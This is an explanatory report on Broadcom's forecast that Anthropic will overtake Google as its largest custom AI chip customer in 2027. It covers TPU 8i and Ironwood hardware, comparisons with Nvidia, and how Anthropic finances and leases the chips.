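# Anthropic overtaking Google as Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer

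## What Broadcom announced in September 2026

On 2 September 2026, Hock Tan, chief executive of the American chip and software company Broadcom, told stock analysts that Anthropic was "on track to become our largest XPU customer in 2027" and would "sustain that in 2028". Anthropic develops the Claude AI models. XPU is Broadcom's term for an AI chip designed for one customer's workloads. Google, which designed the chips Anthropic has on order, has been Broadcom's largest XPU customer until now.

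As of early December 2026, Anthropic overtaking Google is still a forecast for 2027. Broadcom's fiscal 2027 began five weeks ago, and the calendar year has not started.

Tan was speaking on Broadcom's quarterly earnings call. The full transcript is in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), and both CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) and Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) quote the sentence in the same words. It covers only XPUs, not the networking chips, ordinary semiconductors and software that Broadcom also sells. Tan did not say what he was ranking by. Revenue is the natural reading, though number of chips or electric power would also fit. He gave no dollar figure for Anthropic's purchases and did not name Google as the customer being overtaken. The phrase "displacing Google" comes from a Bloomberg story, The Star's *Broadcom forecasts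 explosive AI chip growth* (2026). One sentence before the ranking, Tan said he expected Google's purchases to grow. He also said that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would be Broadcom's second-largest XPU customer on its 2028 plans, which leaves Google third at best in that year.

The ranking came at the end of a short account of Anthropic's plans. Broadcom is deploying one gigawatt of Google's current chip for Anthropic in 2026. Tan expected it to add five gigawatts of the next chip in 2027 and a further ten gigawatts in 2028. Blayne Curtis, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, asked whether the ten gigawatts included Google's share, and Tan said it was "just for Anthropic".

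### What Broadcom sells and how it counts

Broadcom designs semiconductors and leaves most of the manufacturing to other firms, mainly TSMC of Taiwan. It also owns a large software business, whose best-known part is VMware. Broadcom's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for the year to November 2025, lists its products for AI data centres: custom accelerators, Ethernet switches, network cards, optical components and, in some cases, whole racks (cabinets delivered with chips, memory and networking as a working unit). Broadcom reports the accelerators and the networking parts together as "AI semiconductor revenue".

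The accelerators are the XPUs, chips that Broadcom engineers to a single customer's specification. Most AI work still runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, a market that Nvidia dominates. Nvidia sells the same GPU to many buyers, so it has to handle a wide range of workloads. An XPU's designers can devote the chip to the calculations its customer performs most and leave out what that customer does not need. The customer pays for a long development effort before the first chip ships, which makes sense only for a company that will buy in enormous quantities. Broadcom has six such customers. Tan says an XPU matches or beats a GPU on its owner's workloads at half the cost or less, but Broadcom sells XPUs, so his comparison warrants some skepticism.

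Google's XPU is the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*, Google owns the architecture and the software, Broadcom turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can produce, and TSMC fabricates the chip. Broadcom shipped the seventh generation, Ironwood, in volume during 2026. Its successor, the TPU 8i, has more memory and bandwidth. Both are better suited to inference, which is running a finished model to answer its users, than to training a new one. Anthropic did not commission either chip, but it counts as an XPU customer because Broadcom sells it TPUs. These are built to Google's specification but can also run other companies' large models.

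Orders of this size are measured in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one nuclear plant, and a "gigawatt of compute" is the amount of AI hardware that draws that much power. Gigawatts are a better measure than chip counts because chips change between generations, so an order for a million chips would mean something different in 2028 than in 2026. If one chip, with its share of the memory, networking and cooling, draws a kilowatt, a gigawatt runs a million of them. If the next generation draws two kilowatts per chip, the same gigawatt runs half a million, each faster and more expensive. Tan said that a chip's price and power draw rise together, so Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt stays fairly level from one generation to the next.

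Gigawatts are also a practical unit because a buyer has to find the site, the electricity and the building long before the chips arrive, and all of these come in fixed sizes. The industry calls them "land, power and shell", the shell being the data-centre building before the computers go in. A customer with a gigawatt of power can use it for whichever generation of chips is ready. A figure in gigawatts doesn't show how many chips the customer gets or how much of the bill goes to Broadcom.

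Broadcom's financial year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 closed on 1 November 2026, and fiscal 2027 runs from 2 November 2026 to 31 October 2027, so a chip sold in November 2027 counts towards fiscal 2028. Broadcom labelled its long-range revenue figures as fiscal years, but Tan gave the year of Anthropic's first place only as "2027". Later in the call, while discussing gigawatts, he said "we're talking about fiscal years", so he probably meant fiscal 2027 for the ranking too. If Anthropic's lead turns out to be wide, the two-month difference will not matter.

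Broadcom also records most sales before the chips are in use. In its quarterly filing for the period to 3 May, Broadcom (2026) explained that it recognises revenue on most products when title and control pass to the buyer in Penang, Malaysia. Anthropic could therefore become the largest customer by revenue before there was a building ready for some of its chips.

### The quarter to 2 August

The call accompanied the results for Broadcom's third fiscal quarter, which ended on 2 August 2026. Broadcom (2026) reported in its press release that revenue was $29.6 billion, up 86% from a year earlier. AI semiconductor revenue was $16.7 billion, up 221% from a year earlier and 54% from the previous quarter. It made up 56% of the company's sales, compared with 49% the quarter before. Other semiconductors brought in $4.2 billion and software $8.8 billion.

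XPUs brought in about $12.2 billion, or 73% of AI revenue, and networking parts brought in the remaining $4.5 billion or so. Tan said that XPU shipments had grown more than three and a half times in a year and networking revenue more than two and a half times. XPUs, the business in which Anthropic is to become the largest customer, made up about 41% of Broadcom's total revenue for the quarter.

That growth is reducing Broadcom's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods. The margin fell by 2.1 percentage points in the quarter to 75%, and the company expected 73% in the next. Amie Thuener, the chief financial officer, attributed this to the rising share of XPUs and the growing amount of memory in them. Operating income still came to $20.1 billion on Broadcom's preferred measure, which excludes items such as stock-based pay and the amortisation of acquisitions, and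 to $16.0 billion under standard accounting rules.

Tan said Broadcom delivered Ironwood, the current TPU, "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google" during the quarter. Broadcom also began production shipments to Google of the TPU 8i, the chip on which Anthropic's 2027 order depends, and shipped Jalapeño, the first custom chip it has developed with OpenAI.

Broadcom did not disclose how the $12.2 billion was divided between the two. Its annual report attributes about 40% of fiscal 2025 revenue to its five largest end customers but does not name them. Outsiders therefore cannot work out from the published accounts how far Anthropic was behind Google when Tan made his forecast, or whether the gap had begun to close.

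### The outlook to fiscal 2028

Everything else Tan presented was a forecast or a plan. For the fourth quarter, which ended on 1 November, Broadcom expected total revenue of $34.8 billion and AI semiconductor revenue of $21.7 billion. It planned to speed up Ironwood shipments to Anthropic, increase TPU 8i shipments to Google, keep supplying OpenAI and start production shipments of a custom chip for Meta. Broadcom has not yet reported its results for the quarter.

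The fourth-quarter estimate would bring AI semiconductor revenue for fiscal 2026 to $58 billion, up 186%. Broadcom had already recorded about $36 billion of that by 2 September. Tan expected the total to double to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and again to $230 billion in fiscal 2028. The 186% rise implies revenue of about $20 billion in fiscal 2025, so Broadcom was forecasting an elevenfold increase in three years.

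| Period | AI semiconductor revenue | Status on 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, to 3 May 2026 | $10.8 billion | Reported |
| Third quarter, to 2 August 2026 | $16.7 billion | Reported |
| Fourth quarter, to 1 November 2026 | $21.7 billion | Forecast |
| Fiscal 2026 | $58 billion | About $36 billion reported, the rest forecast |
| Fiscal 2027 | About $115 billion | Forecast |
| Fiscal 2028 | $230 billion | Forecast |

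Broadcom raised its nearer-term forecasts. In June, management had forecast $56 billion for fiscal 2026 and more than $100 billion for fiscal 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

Tan presented the new figures as cautious. He said that Broadcom had "secured the supply" for both years and that demand exceeded the outlook for 2027. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked what could push the number higher. Tan replied that Broadcom could ship significantly more, but that he sometimes doubted whether customers would have the chips running on time. He said he had based the 2028 figure on the data-centre sites that customers would have ready and on Broadcom's supply of advanced wafers, substrates (on which chips sit) and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside the processor). The two years together come to $345 billion, which he rounded up to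 $350 billion. CRN quotes him as confident that "we will ship" that amount. StatementDog's transcript has "won't", which must be an error because it contradicts the forecast he was giving.

The available figures give only a rough idea of how much of this customers are contractually obliged to buy. On 3 May, Broadcom had $164.6 billion of firmly committed business that it had not yet delivered, including a long-term contract for custom AI accelerators signed in the preceding three months. It expected to recognise about 30% of that, or some $49 billion, as revenue within a year. The total includes software as well as chips, but excludes contracts that customers may cancel at will, contracts of a year or less, and anything signed after 3 May. It therefore cannot be used to check the $345 billion outlook, but it suggests that at the start of summer a good part of that outlook depended on orders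 that customers had not yet placed or could still cancel.

Broadcom's press release contains the quarter's results and guidance for the fourth quarter, and it does not mention Anthropic or Google. The ranking of customers and the revenue figures for fiscal 2027 and 2028 come only from the call. Tan gave them in his prepared opening statement, and Thuener repeated the revenue figures in hers. The company's head of investor relations had begun the call by referring listeners to the risk factors in Broadcom's filings. The risks listed in the press release include the loss of significant customers and changes in the timing and volume of their demand.

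Broadcom's share price moved little after the news. *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the shares fell almost 2% at first, after the company forecast fourth-quarter revenue slightly below analysts' expectations. The Star reported that they were up about 1% in late trading, after Tan gave the longer-term outlook.

Thuener said that Broadcom was providing the two-year outlook to show the trajectory of its growth and did "not intend to update it on a quarterly basis". If a later report omitted fiscal 2027, that would therefore not indicate whether the forecast was holding. Broadcom plans to publish its fourth-quarter and full-year results on 9 December 2026, which will show whether it reached the $21.7 billion and the $58 billion. Both figures concern fiscal 2026, when Tan did not expect Anthropic to be the largest custom-chip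 customer.

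## How Google and Broadcom make a TPU

The TPUs on order for Anthropic began as a Google design for Google's own models. Years before a chip ships, Google has to decide what arithmetic it performs, how much memory it carries and how it connects to other chips. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes that the company saw the demand for inference coming several years ago. It therefore split the current generation into two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i mainly for inference. Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models, helped design them.

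Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. A TPU does this in a grid of small multipliers called a systolic array. Ironwood's grid is 256 cells by 256 and can do 65,536 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay in the grid while the data flows past them. Each cell passes its partial result directly to the next, which avoids sending it to memory and back, a trip that would take far longer than the multiplication.

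### From specification to cluster

Broadcom turns Google's architecture into a design that TSMC can manufacture, working out where the circuits go, how the wires run between them and whether every signal arrives on time. It also oversees fabrication and packaging at TSMC, according to Jon Peddie Research. A mistake found after the finished design is sent to the factory, a step called tape-out, can delay the chip by months. Tan said that Broadcom has consistently brought TPUs to production faster than anyone else, without redoing a design.

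Press reports have disagreed about which of the two new chips is Broadcom's. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) credited Broadcom with the 8t and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek with the 8i, and expected both in late 2027. Tan said the reverse in September, when Broadcom was already shipping the 8i. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) also attributes the 8t to MediaTek.

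Broadcom also contributes its own circuits to the design. The first one Tan listed is the SerDes, short for serialiser/deserialiser. Inside a chip, data moves along thousands of parallel wires, but the edge of the chip has room for far fewer connections. A SerDes packs the parallel data into a single fast stream, and a matching circuit at the other end unpacks it. The newest SerDes in Broadcom's switches carry 200 gigabits per second per lane. A large model needs many chips working together, so the speed of these links limits the group's performance.

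Tan also listed chip-to-chip connections. Some of these are inside the TPU, because one "chip" may contain several pieces of silicon, called dies. Ironwood has two, each with its own processing core and half the memory. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* says the split makes manufacturing cheaper and more efficient, and that the link between the two dies is six times as fast as a link to a neighbouring chip. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers Google's presentation at that engineering conference, reports that the 8i has its processing cores and external connections on separate dies.

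TSMC prints the dies on silicon wafers. The dies are then joined to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 8i has eight stacks of HBM around its processor. Ordinary circuit boards cannot carry enough wires between the processor and memory, so the two sit side by side on a thin layer with much finer wiring. That layer sits on a substrate that connects the package to the board. The industry calls this advanced packaging. Broadcom designs the processor's connections to the memory and oversees the assembly.

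Broadcom also buys the memory and marks it up 15% to 20%, at least under what Counterpoint Research calls Broadcom's "turnkey" model. But CRN reported that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers. That report is hard to reconcile with Thuener's account of the falling gross margin, because more memory in each XPU could lower the margin only if Broadcom bought the memory and resold it.

Each board holds four finished packages and a conventional processor that feeds them data. Sixteen boards make a rack of 64 Ironwood chips, wired as a cube with four chips along each edge. Every chip connects directly to six neighbours, and the connections wrap around between opposite faces of the cube, a layout called a torus. Optical switches, which steer beams of light with mirrors, join up to 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips, into a "pod". If a chip fails, the switches can route around it within seconds.

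A full Ironwood pod needs nearly 10 megawatts, and the chip-analysis site xpu.pub infers from this that each chip uses about one kilowatt. Broadcom is deploying a gigawatt of Ironwood for Anthropic in 2026, which would be about a hundred pods, or some 900,000 chips. The number would be somewhat lower if the gigawatt also has to power the cooling.

The chips in a pod communicate over Google's own network, the inter-chip interconnect. Traffic between pods, storage and the rest of the data centre goes through Ethernet switches, chips that read the address on each packet of data and forward it. Broadcom's current model, the Tomahawk 6, handles 102.4 terabits per second, and TechInsights' *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Ushers in the Terabit Ethernet Era* (2025) describes it as suitable for clusters of more than a million XPUs. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor business, said on the September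 call that "pretty much all" of the large companies building XPUs with Broadcom use it. He did not name them, but Broadcom's long-term agreement with Google covers networking parts as well as TPUs.

### Ironwood and the TPU 8i side by side

Anthropic's order moves from Ironwood in 2026 to the TPU 8i in 2027. The Ironwood figures below come from Google Cloud's documentation. The 8i figures come from Vahdat and from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

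| | Ironwood | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| HBM per chip | 192 GiB (about 206 GB) | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7,380 GB per second | 8,601 GB per second |
| Memory on the processor itself (SRAM) | 128 MB, implied by Google's "3x" | 384 MB |
| Peak computing speed | 4,614 teraflops with 8-bit numbers | 10,100 teraflops with 4-bit numbers |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 9.6 terabits per second | 19.2 terabits per second |
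| Largest pod | 9,216 chips | 1,152 chips |
| Longest route among 1,024 chips | 16 hops | 7 hops |

HBM has to hold the model's weights and a record of every conversation in progress. That record, called the KV cache, avoids reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word, and it grows as the conversation does. A model with 1.5 trillion weights of one byte each would need eight Ironwood chips or six 8i chips for the weights alone. The remaining memory determines how many users the group of chips can serve at once.

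Memory bandwidth determines how fast the answer appears. To generate each token, a fragment of a word, the chips must read the relevant weights from memory, and the multipliers are idle for much of that time. Ironwood can read its entire HBM in about 28 milliseconds. The 8i needs about 33 milliseconds because its capacity grew more than its bandwidth. Storing weights in four bits instead of eight would more than make up the difference, because each weight would take half as long to read.

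The 8i's larger SRAM also means the chip accesses HBM less often. Vahdat writes that the SRAM keeps "a model's active working set entirely on-chip", but this can only mean the data the chip is using at a given moment, because the HBM next to the SRAM is 750 times larger.

The 8i's computing speed is given for 4-bit numbers and Ironwood's for 8-bit numbers, so the apparent doubling is not a like-for-like comparison. A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second, and a chip can do more of them if each number has fewer bits. Gupta and Mugazambi say that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the output of the 8t's matrix unit. If the same is true of the 8i, its 8-bit speed would be about 5,050 teraflops, only 9% above Ironwood's. Ironwood has no native 4-bit mode, but 4-bit numbers are less accurate, so the gain in speed depends on whether a model still works well enough with them.

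Google deliberately made the pod eight times smaller. Many large models are now a "mixture of experts", divided into sub-networks, and each token uses only a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so any chip may need to send data to any other. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest route is half of each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The 8i's layout, which Google calls Boardfly, connects eight boards directly to one another as a group and links 36 groups, so that no route exceeds seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi say that at most 1,024 chips are active, and the other 128 are presumably spares.

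The 8i also has a dedicated circuit for adding up partial results from many cores, a step that happens constantly when a model is spread across chips. Google says the circuit cuts the on-chip delay by up to a factor of five. Google has not said how much faster this makes the whole system, as xpu.pub pointed out.

For inference overall, Google claims the 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood and up to twice the performance per watt. The per-watt figure matters more for an order measured in gigawatts. If the 8i achieved the full doubling, Anthropic's five gigawatts in 2027 would do ten times the inference work of its one gigawatt in 2026.

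Tan called both chips optimised for inference, but Google Cloud presents Ironwood as a training chip too, and Ibarra and colleagues say that Anthropic uses TPUs mainly for training. Google also recommends the 8i for post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. In November, Vahdat announced two more chips in the family in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026). According to Google, the 8i Max has twice the computing power, SRAM and memory bandwidth of the 8i. Tan described his plan for Anthropic before that announcement and mentioned only the 8i.

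### The claims against Nvidia

Tan told analysts that the 8i's performance "is comparable, if not surpasses" that of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. He gave no measurements and did not specify the model, number format or response time, any of which could change the result.

Google's technical documents neither support nor contradict the claim, because they compare the 8i only with Ironwood. Outsiders have had little chance to test the chip. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, a product page that already includes the models announced in November, still lists the 8i as "coming soon". Google also plans to rent out Vera Rubin machines alongside its TPUs, and Google Cloud introduces them by saying that "one size doesn't fit all". Google would have less reason to offer these machines if the 8i were the better choice for every customer.

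Neither of the two sets of benchmark results published on 16 November settles Tan's claim. NVIDIA (2026) announced that Vera Rubin led MLPerf Endpoints, a test of how well systems serve AI agents. Nvidia was reporting on its own product, and the result bears on Tan's claim only if the 8i was among the competitors. Google (2026) published ten results from MLPerf's training benchmark, but they were for Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, the generation before the one Tan was talking about.

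Tom's Hardware considered individual Nvidia GPUs faster and saw Google's advantage in how many chips it can link together. Peak speed is a poor guide to inference performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, compares chips by their memory and their links to one another as well as their arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues expect the 8i to be competitive with a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, now that it can handle 4-bit numbers. But that is a prediction, and Tan's statement is so far the only evidence that the 8i matches or beats Vera Rubin.

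Some outside evidence supports Tan's claim about cost, but the evidence he cited does not. Tan first said "half the cost of a GPU" while discussing OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño. Later in the call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated that Broadcom would earn $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, whereas a competitor had suggested "something like" $40 billion. Tan answered that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU and that Rasgon had "made my point exactly".

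Rasgon's figures don't show that, because Broadcom's revenue leaves out what the customer has to buy from other companies. The financing that closed in June for Anthropic's one-gigawatt deployment came to $35 billion, about three times Rasgon's estimate and not far below the competitor's $40 billion. A price per gigawatt also doesn't account for how much work the hardware does with the power.

Ibarra and colleagues did measure the work. They ran Qwen3.5, an openly available model with 397 billion parameters, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, both from the Blackwell generation. All three used 8-bit numbers, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. They then divided each chip's output by their own estimate of what it costs to own and run for an hour. From their results, the cost of a token on Ironwood works out as follows:

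| Setting | Compared with B200 | Compared with B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second for each user, outside buyer's costs | 82% | 66% |
| 20 tokens per second for each user, outside buyer's costs | 66% | 51% |
| 20 tokens per second for each user, Google's internal costs | 57% | 43% |

Ironwood costs less than half as much only in the one case that uses Google's internal costs, which Anthropic doesn't get. At the slower setting, users also waited longer for the first token, an average of 5.4 seconds on Ironwood compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. The savings came mostly from Ironwood's lower estimated hourly cost, since the Nvidia chips were faster at most settings. In a comparison based on the time to a complete answer, the B200 was cheaper at around 30 seconds.

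Nvidia did better still when it could use features that Ironwood lacked. Its GPUs kept the lead when they used 4-bit numbers. A rack of 72 GB300 GPUs, with some chips processing prompts while others generated answers, delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times. Google's public software could not yet divide the work that way efficiently, although Google has done so internally for years.

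These were the first third-party inference results for Ironwood, but they were not wholly independent. Google chose the model and its engineers tuned the software. SemiAnalysis has also favoured TPUs for years and was already calling them "neck and neck" with Nvidia in November 2025. By the time *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan et al., 2026) returned to the subject in November 2026, Nvidia had made a counter-submission.

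Even so, the tests make a substantial saving over Blackwell plausible. If the 8i really delivers 80% more per dollar than Ironwood, its tokens would cost about 45% as much as a B200's at the faster setting, which would support Tan's claim. But buyers in 2027 will choose between the 8i and Vera Rubin, and no outside test has compared their costs.

### Running Anthropic's models on Google's chip

Tan argues generally that a chip developed around a company's own models will outperform any GPU. This may be true of Google and OpenAI, but Anthropic is buying a chip that Google tuned for Gemini. This works because Claude and Gemini are both large language models that rely on the same basic operations, above all matrix multiplication, and nothing in the chip's grid of multipliers is specific to Gemini's weights. Google now also designs TPUs with outside customers in mind, according to ServeTheHome,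 though its own workloads are still very important.

How well a model runs on a TPU depends partly on the model's dimensions. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. In its attention layers, which relate each word to earlier ones, the tables are 128 numbers wide. Ironwood's grid is 256 wide, so half of it multiplies zeros. A width of 64 would leave three-quarters of the grid idle. An Nvidia GPU loses almost nothing at these widths because it works in smaller blocks. Anthropic designs its own models, so it can choose dimensions that fill the grid, but it must do so before training begins.

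The software takes more work. Developers usually describe a model in PyTorch or JAX, two Python toolkits. On an Nvidia GPU, the model then runs through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which includes many finely tuned routines called kernels. A TPU can't run CUDA code, so a Google compiler named XLA translates the model into TPU instructions. JAX was easier to use with TPUs, while PyTorch models needed an extra translation layer that caused many problems. Google has been replacing that layer with TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU like any other device.

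Translation gets a model running, but usually not at a competitive speed. Engineers still have to use Pallas, Google's kernel language, to write kernels for the most demanding steps. They also have to decide how to divide the model among chips, connect it to the software that groups users' requests, and check that its answers remain accurate. Tuning Qwen3.5 and other models for Ironwood took hundreds of hours of engineering. In a test on a much smaller Qwen model, changing the size of the data blocks one kernel processed raised text generation speed by 49%. A model whose dimensions suit the TPU needs weeks of such work, according to Ibarra and colleagues, and one whose dimensions don't may need new kernels before it matches a GPU.

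Anthropic already uses TPUs heavily, so it must have done much of this for Claude. Moving to the 8i should be easier than moving from Nvidia. Gupta and Mugazambi say that code written for Ironwood in JAX or PyTorch will run on the new chip, and that XLA will handle the different network.

Several improvements for Qwen3.5 used custom kernels to shift work onto Ironwood's SparseCores, small auxiliary processors that are good at moving irregular data. The 8i has no SparseCores, because Google replaced them with the circuit for combining results. If Anthropic's engineers have used the same technique for Claude, they will have to rewrite those kernels for the 8i.

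## How Anthropic came to buy Google's chips from Broadcom

Anthropic ran its models on TPUs rented from Google Cloud before it ordered any through Broadcom. Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, disclosed Anthropic's first order in September 2025 without naming the buyer.

### The orders from September 2025 to September 2026

On that month's earnings call, Tan told analysts that Broadcom had gained a fourth XPU customer, which had placed more than $10 billion of orders. Broadcom's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records the order as being for "AI rigs", almost certainly a mishearing of "AI racks". The order was large for Broadcom, whose AI semiconductor revenue had been $5.2 billion in the latest quarter. Tan planned to ship most of it in 2026.

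Anthropic was buying Google's Ironwood chip, but Tan had introduced the buyer as one of several prospects working with Broadcom "on their own AI accelerators", which suggested a company with its own chip design. Because Ironwood already existed, Anthropic could go from prospect to what Tan called "immediate and fairly substantial demand" within months.

In October 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with Google for up to one million TPUs, which would bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. In December, Tan told analysts that the fourth customer was Anthropic, which had placed the $10 billion order for Ironwood racks and had since ordered another $11 billion for delivery in late 2026. If none of the racks had shipped by then, the two orders made up 29% of Broadcom's $73 billion AI backlog.

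From March 2026, Tan described Broadcom's supply to Anthropic in gigawatts instead of dollars. He said Broadcom was "off to a very good start in 2026" in supplying Anthropic with one gigawatt, the business news site Verdict reported, and he expected Anthropic to need more than three gigawatts in 2027. In April, Broadcom announced about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. The figure was five gigawatts by June, and in September it was five in 2027 and ten more in 2028.

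Most of the gigawatt figures are successive versions of one plan, and the latest version comes to 16 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Adding all the figures together gives 27.5 gigawatts, but that counts some capacity more than once.

| Disclosed | Figure | Relation to earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over $10 billion of racks | First order |
| October 2025 | Up to one million TPUs, agreed with Google | Overlaps with Broadcom's orders |
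| December 2025 | $11 billion, for late 2026 | Adds to the $10 billion |
| March 2026 | 1 gigawatt in 2026 | Probably the same hardware as the two orders |
| March 2026 | Over 3 gigawatts in 2027 | Adds to the 1 gigawatt |
| April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | Replaces "over 3" |
| June 2026 | 5 gigawatts | Replaces 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 5 gigawatts in 2027 | Repeats the June figure |
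| September 2026 | 10 gigawatts in 2028 | Adds to the 5 |

The replacements are inferences from the dates, since Broadcom has not publicly reconciled the figures. The April figure is the least certain, because Broadcom said only that the 3.5 gigawatts would begin in 2027. Tom's Hardware confirms that this capacity is in addition to the gigawatt for 2026.

It is less clear who supplies the million chips in the October 2025 agreement. Tom's Hardware attributes the whole 2026 gigawatt to that agreement, which it describes as a Google Cloud deal, while Tan counts a gigawatt in 2026 as Broadcom's own supply to Anthropic. Both accounts could fit SemiAnalysis's November 2025 estimate that Broadcom would sell Anthropic about 400,000 of the million chips directly, as the $10 billion of racks, and that Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud.

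Tan announced the $11 billion order two weeks later. At the same price per chip, the two orders' combined $21 billion would buy about 840,000 Ironwoods, which draw a little over 0.9 gigawatts. That is close to Tan's one gigawatt, which suggests he was describing the same two orders in gigawatts instead of dollars. A purchase of that size also means that Anthropic either rents far fewer than 600,000 chips from Google or has gone well past a million in total.

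The figures also differ in how firm they are. The $21 billion consisted of orders, while the gigawatts for 2027 and 2028 are what Tan expects Broadcom to deploy and may exceed what has been ordered. Tan made the same distinction for Meta in the June call that MarketBeat transcribed, saying Broadcom had agreed to deploy three gigawatts through 2028 but had so far received an order for one.

### The April 2026 filing

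Broadcom announced the 3.5 gigawatts on 6 April in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the form American companies use to disclose important events between quarterly reports. In the same filing, Broadcom also announced a long-term supply agreement with Google.

In the first sentence, Broadcom wrote that it had expanded an existing collaboration with Google and Anthropic. It said that from 2027 Anthropic "will access through Broadcom approximately 3.5 gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity, as part of the "multiple gigawatts" Anthropic had committed to. The 3.5 gigawatts are therefore Broadcom's portion of a larger commitment. Anthropic announced the expansion as one partnership with both companies, and *Anthropic multi-gigawatt compute transaction*, by its lawyers at Davis Polk, likewise describes a single agreement with both.

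The second sentence makes Anthropic's consumption of the added capacity "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". Broadcom did not define success, give a revenue threshold or say who would decide whether Anthropic had met the condition. The condition could be a contractual right to take less capacity if sales disappoint, or a warning to investors that a young company might not be able to pay. Its placement in the description of the deal, before the standard paragraph on forward-looking statements, slightly favours the contractual reading. Under either reading, the sale of 3.5 gigawatts was not guaranteed in April.

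In the third sentence, Broadcom disclosed that the parties were still "in discussions with certain operational and financial partners", so they had agreed on the amount of computing power before settling who would run the machines or provide the money.

By the autumn Anthropic had taken on firmer obligations. Its prospectus, the document published before a public share sale, includes a $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPU capacity for five years, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that certain defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due at once. The April condition may have let Anthropic take less, but it probably has less freedom to do so with the hardware it has leased since.

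### Two ways to get a TPU

Verdict reported in April that Anthropic expected to get the new capacity partly through Google Cloud and partly as TPUs supplied through Broadcom. Payment works differently for each, though the chips may be identical.

Renting from Google Cloud is the simpler arrangement. Google orders the chips from Broadcom, installs them in its data centres, runs them and bills Anthropic for their use. Google pays Broadcom for the chips whether it rents them to Anthropic or keeps them for Gemini. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, or about $16.5 billion a year. Some of that money may go on services other than TPUs.

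The second route is part of a strategy that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. Anthropic leases the chips itself and places them in dedicated buildings that contractors run for it (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The first of these sites opened this year. One of the contractors named in the prospectus is Fluidstack, which builds and runs data centres for AI developers.

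Anthropic gives a commercial reason for taking on the extra work. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic but also compete with it. Anthropic's prospectus warns that they could put their own needs first and learn about its business from how it uses their machines (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Buying hardware from Broadcom avoids both problems, although the chip is still Google's. It also makes Anthropic more dependent on Broadcom, and the prospectus lists Broadcom's pricing and hardware decisions among its risks.

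For the 2026 deployment, a financing company called AI XPV Platform buys the racks from Broadcom with investors' money and leases them to Anthropic for five years, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic chose the equipment but never owns it. Broadcom is paid upfront, and Anthropic's rent repays the investors.

An Anthropic subsidiary leases later hardware from Broadcom itself. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees under an equipment lease published with the prospectus. Anthropic may cover up to $42 billion of those fees with notes, a form of debt, instead of cash.

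Judging by the contracts, Broadcom must be the lessor for at least a large part of the $125.2 billion lease. The notes can fund only the fees that the Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom, and KSL calculates that they could finance about a third of the lease. Forlini, however, describes Anthropic as leasing the computing power from the partners that provide the buildings.

| | Google Cloud | Broadcom hardware, 2026 | Broadcom hardware, later lease |
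|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders from Broadcom | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who owns the hardware | Google | AI XPV Platform | Broadcom, unless a financing company takes it over |
| Who operates it | Google | Contractors working for Anthropic | Contractors working for Anthropic |
| Whom Anthropic pays for it | Google | AI XPV Platform | Broadcom |
| Who pays Broadcom | Google | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic, partly in notes |

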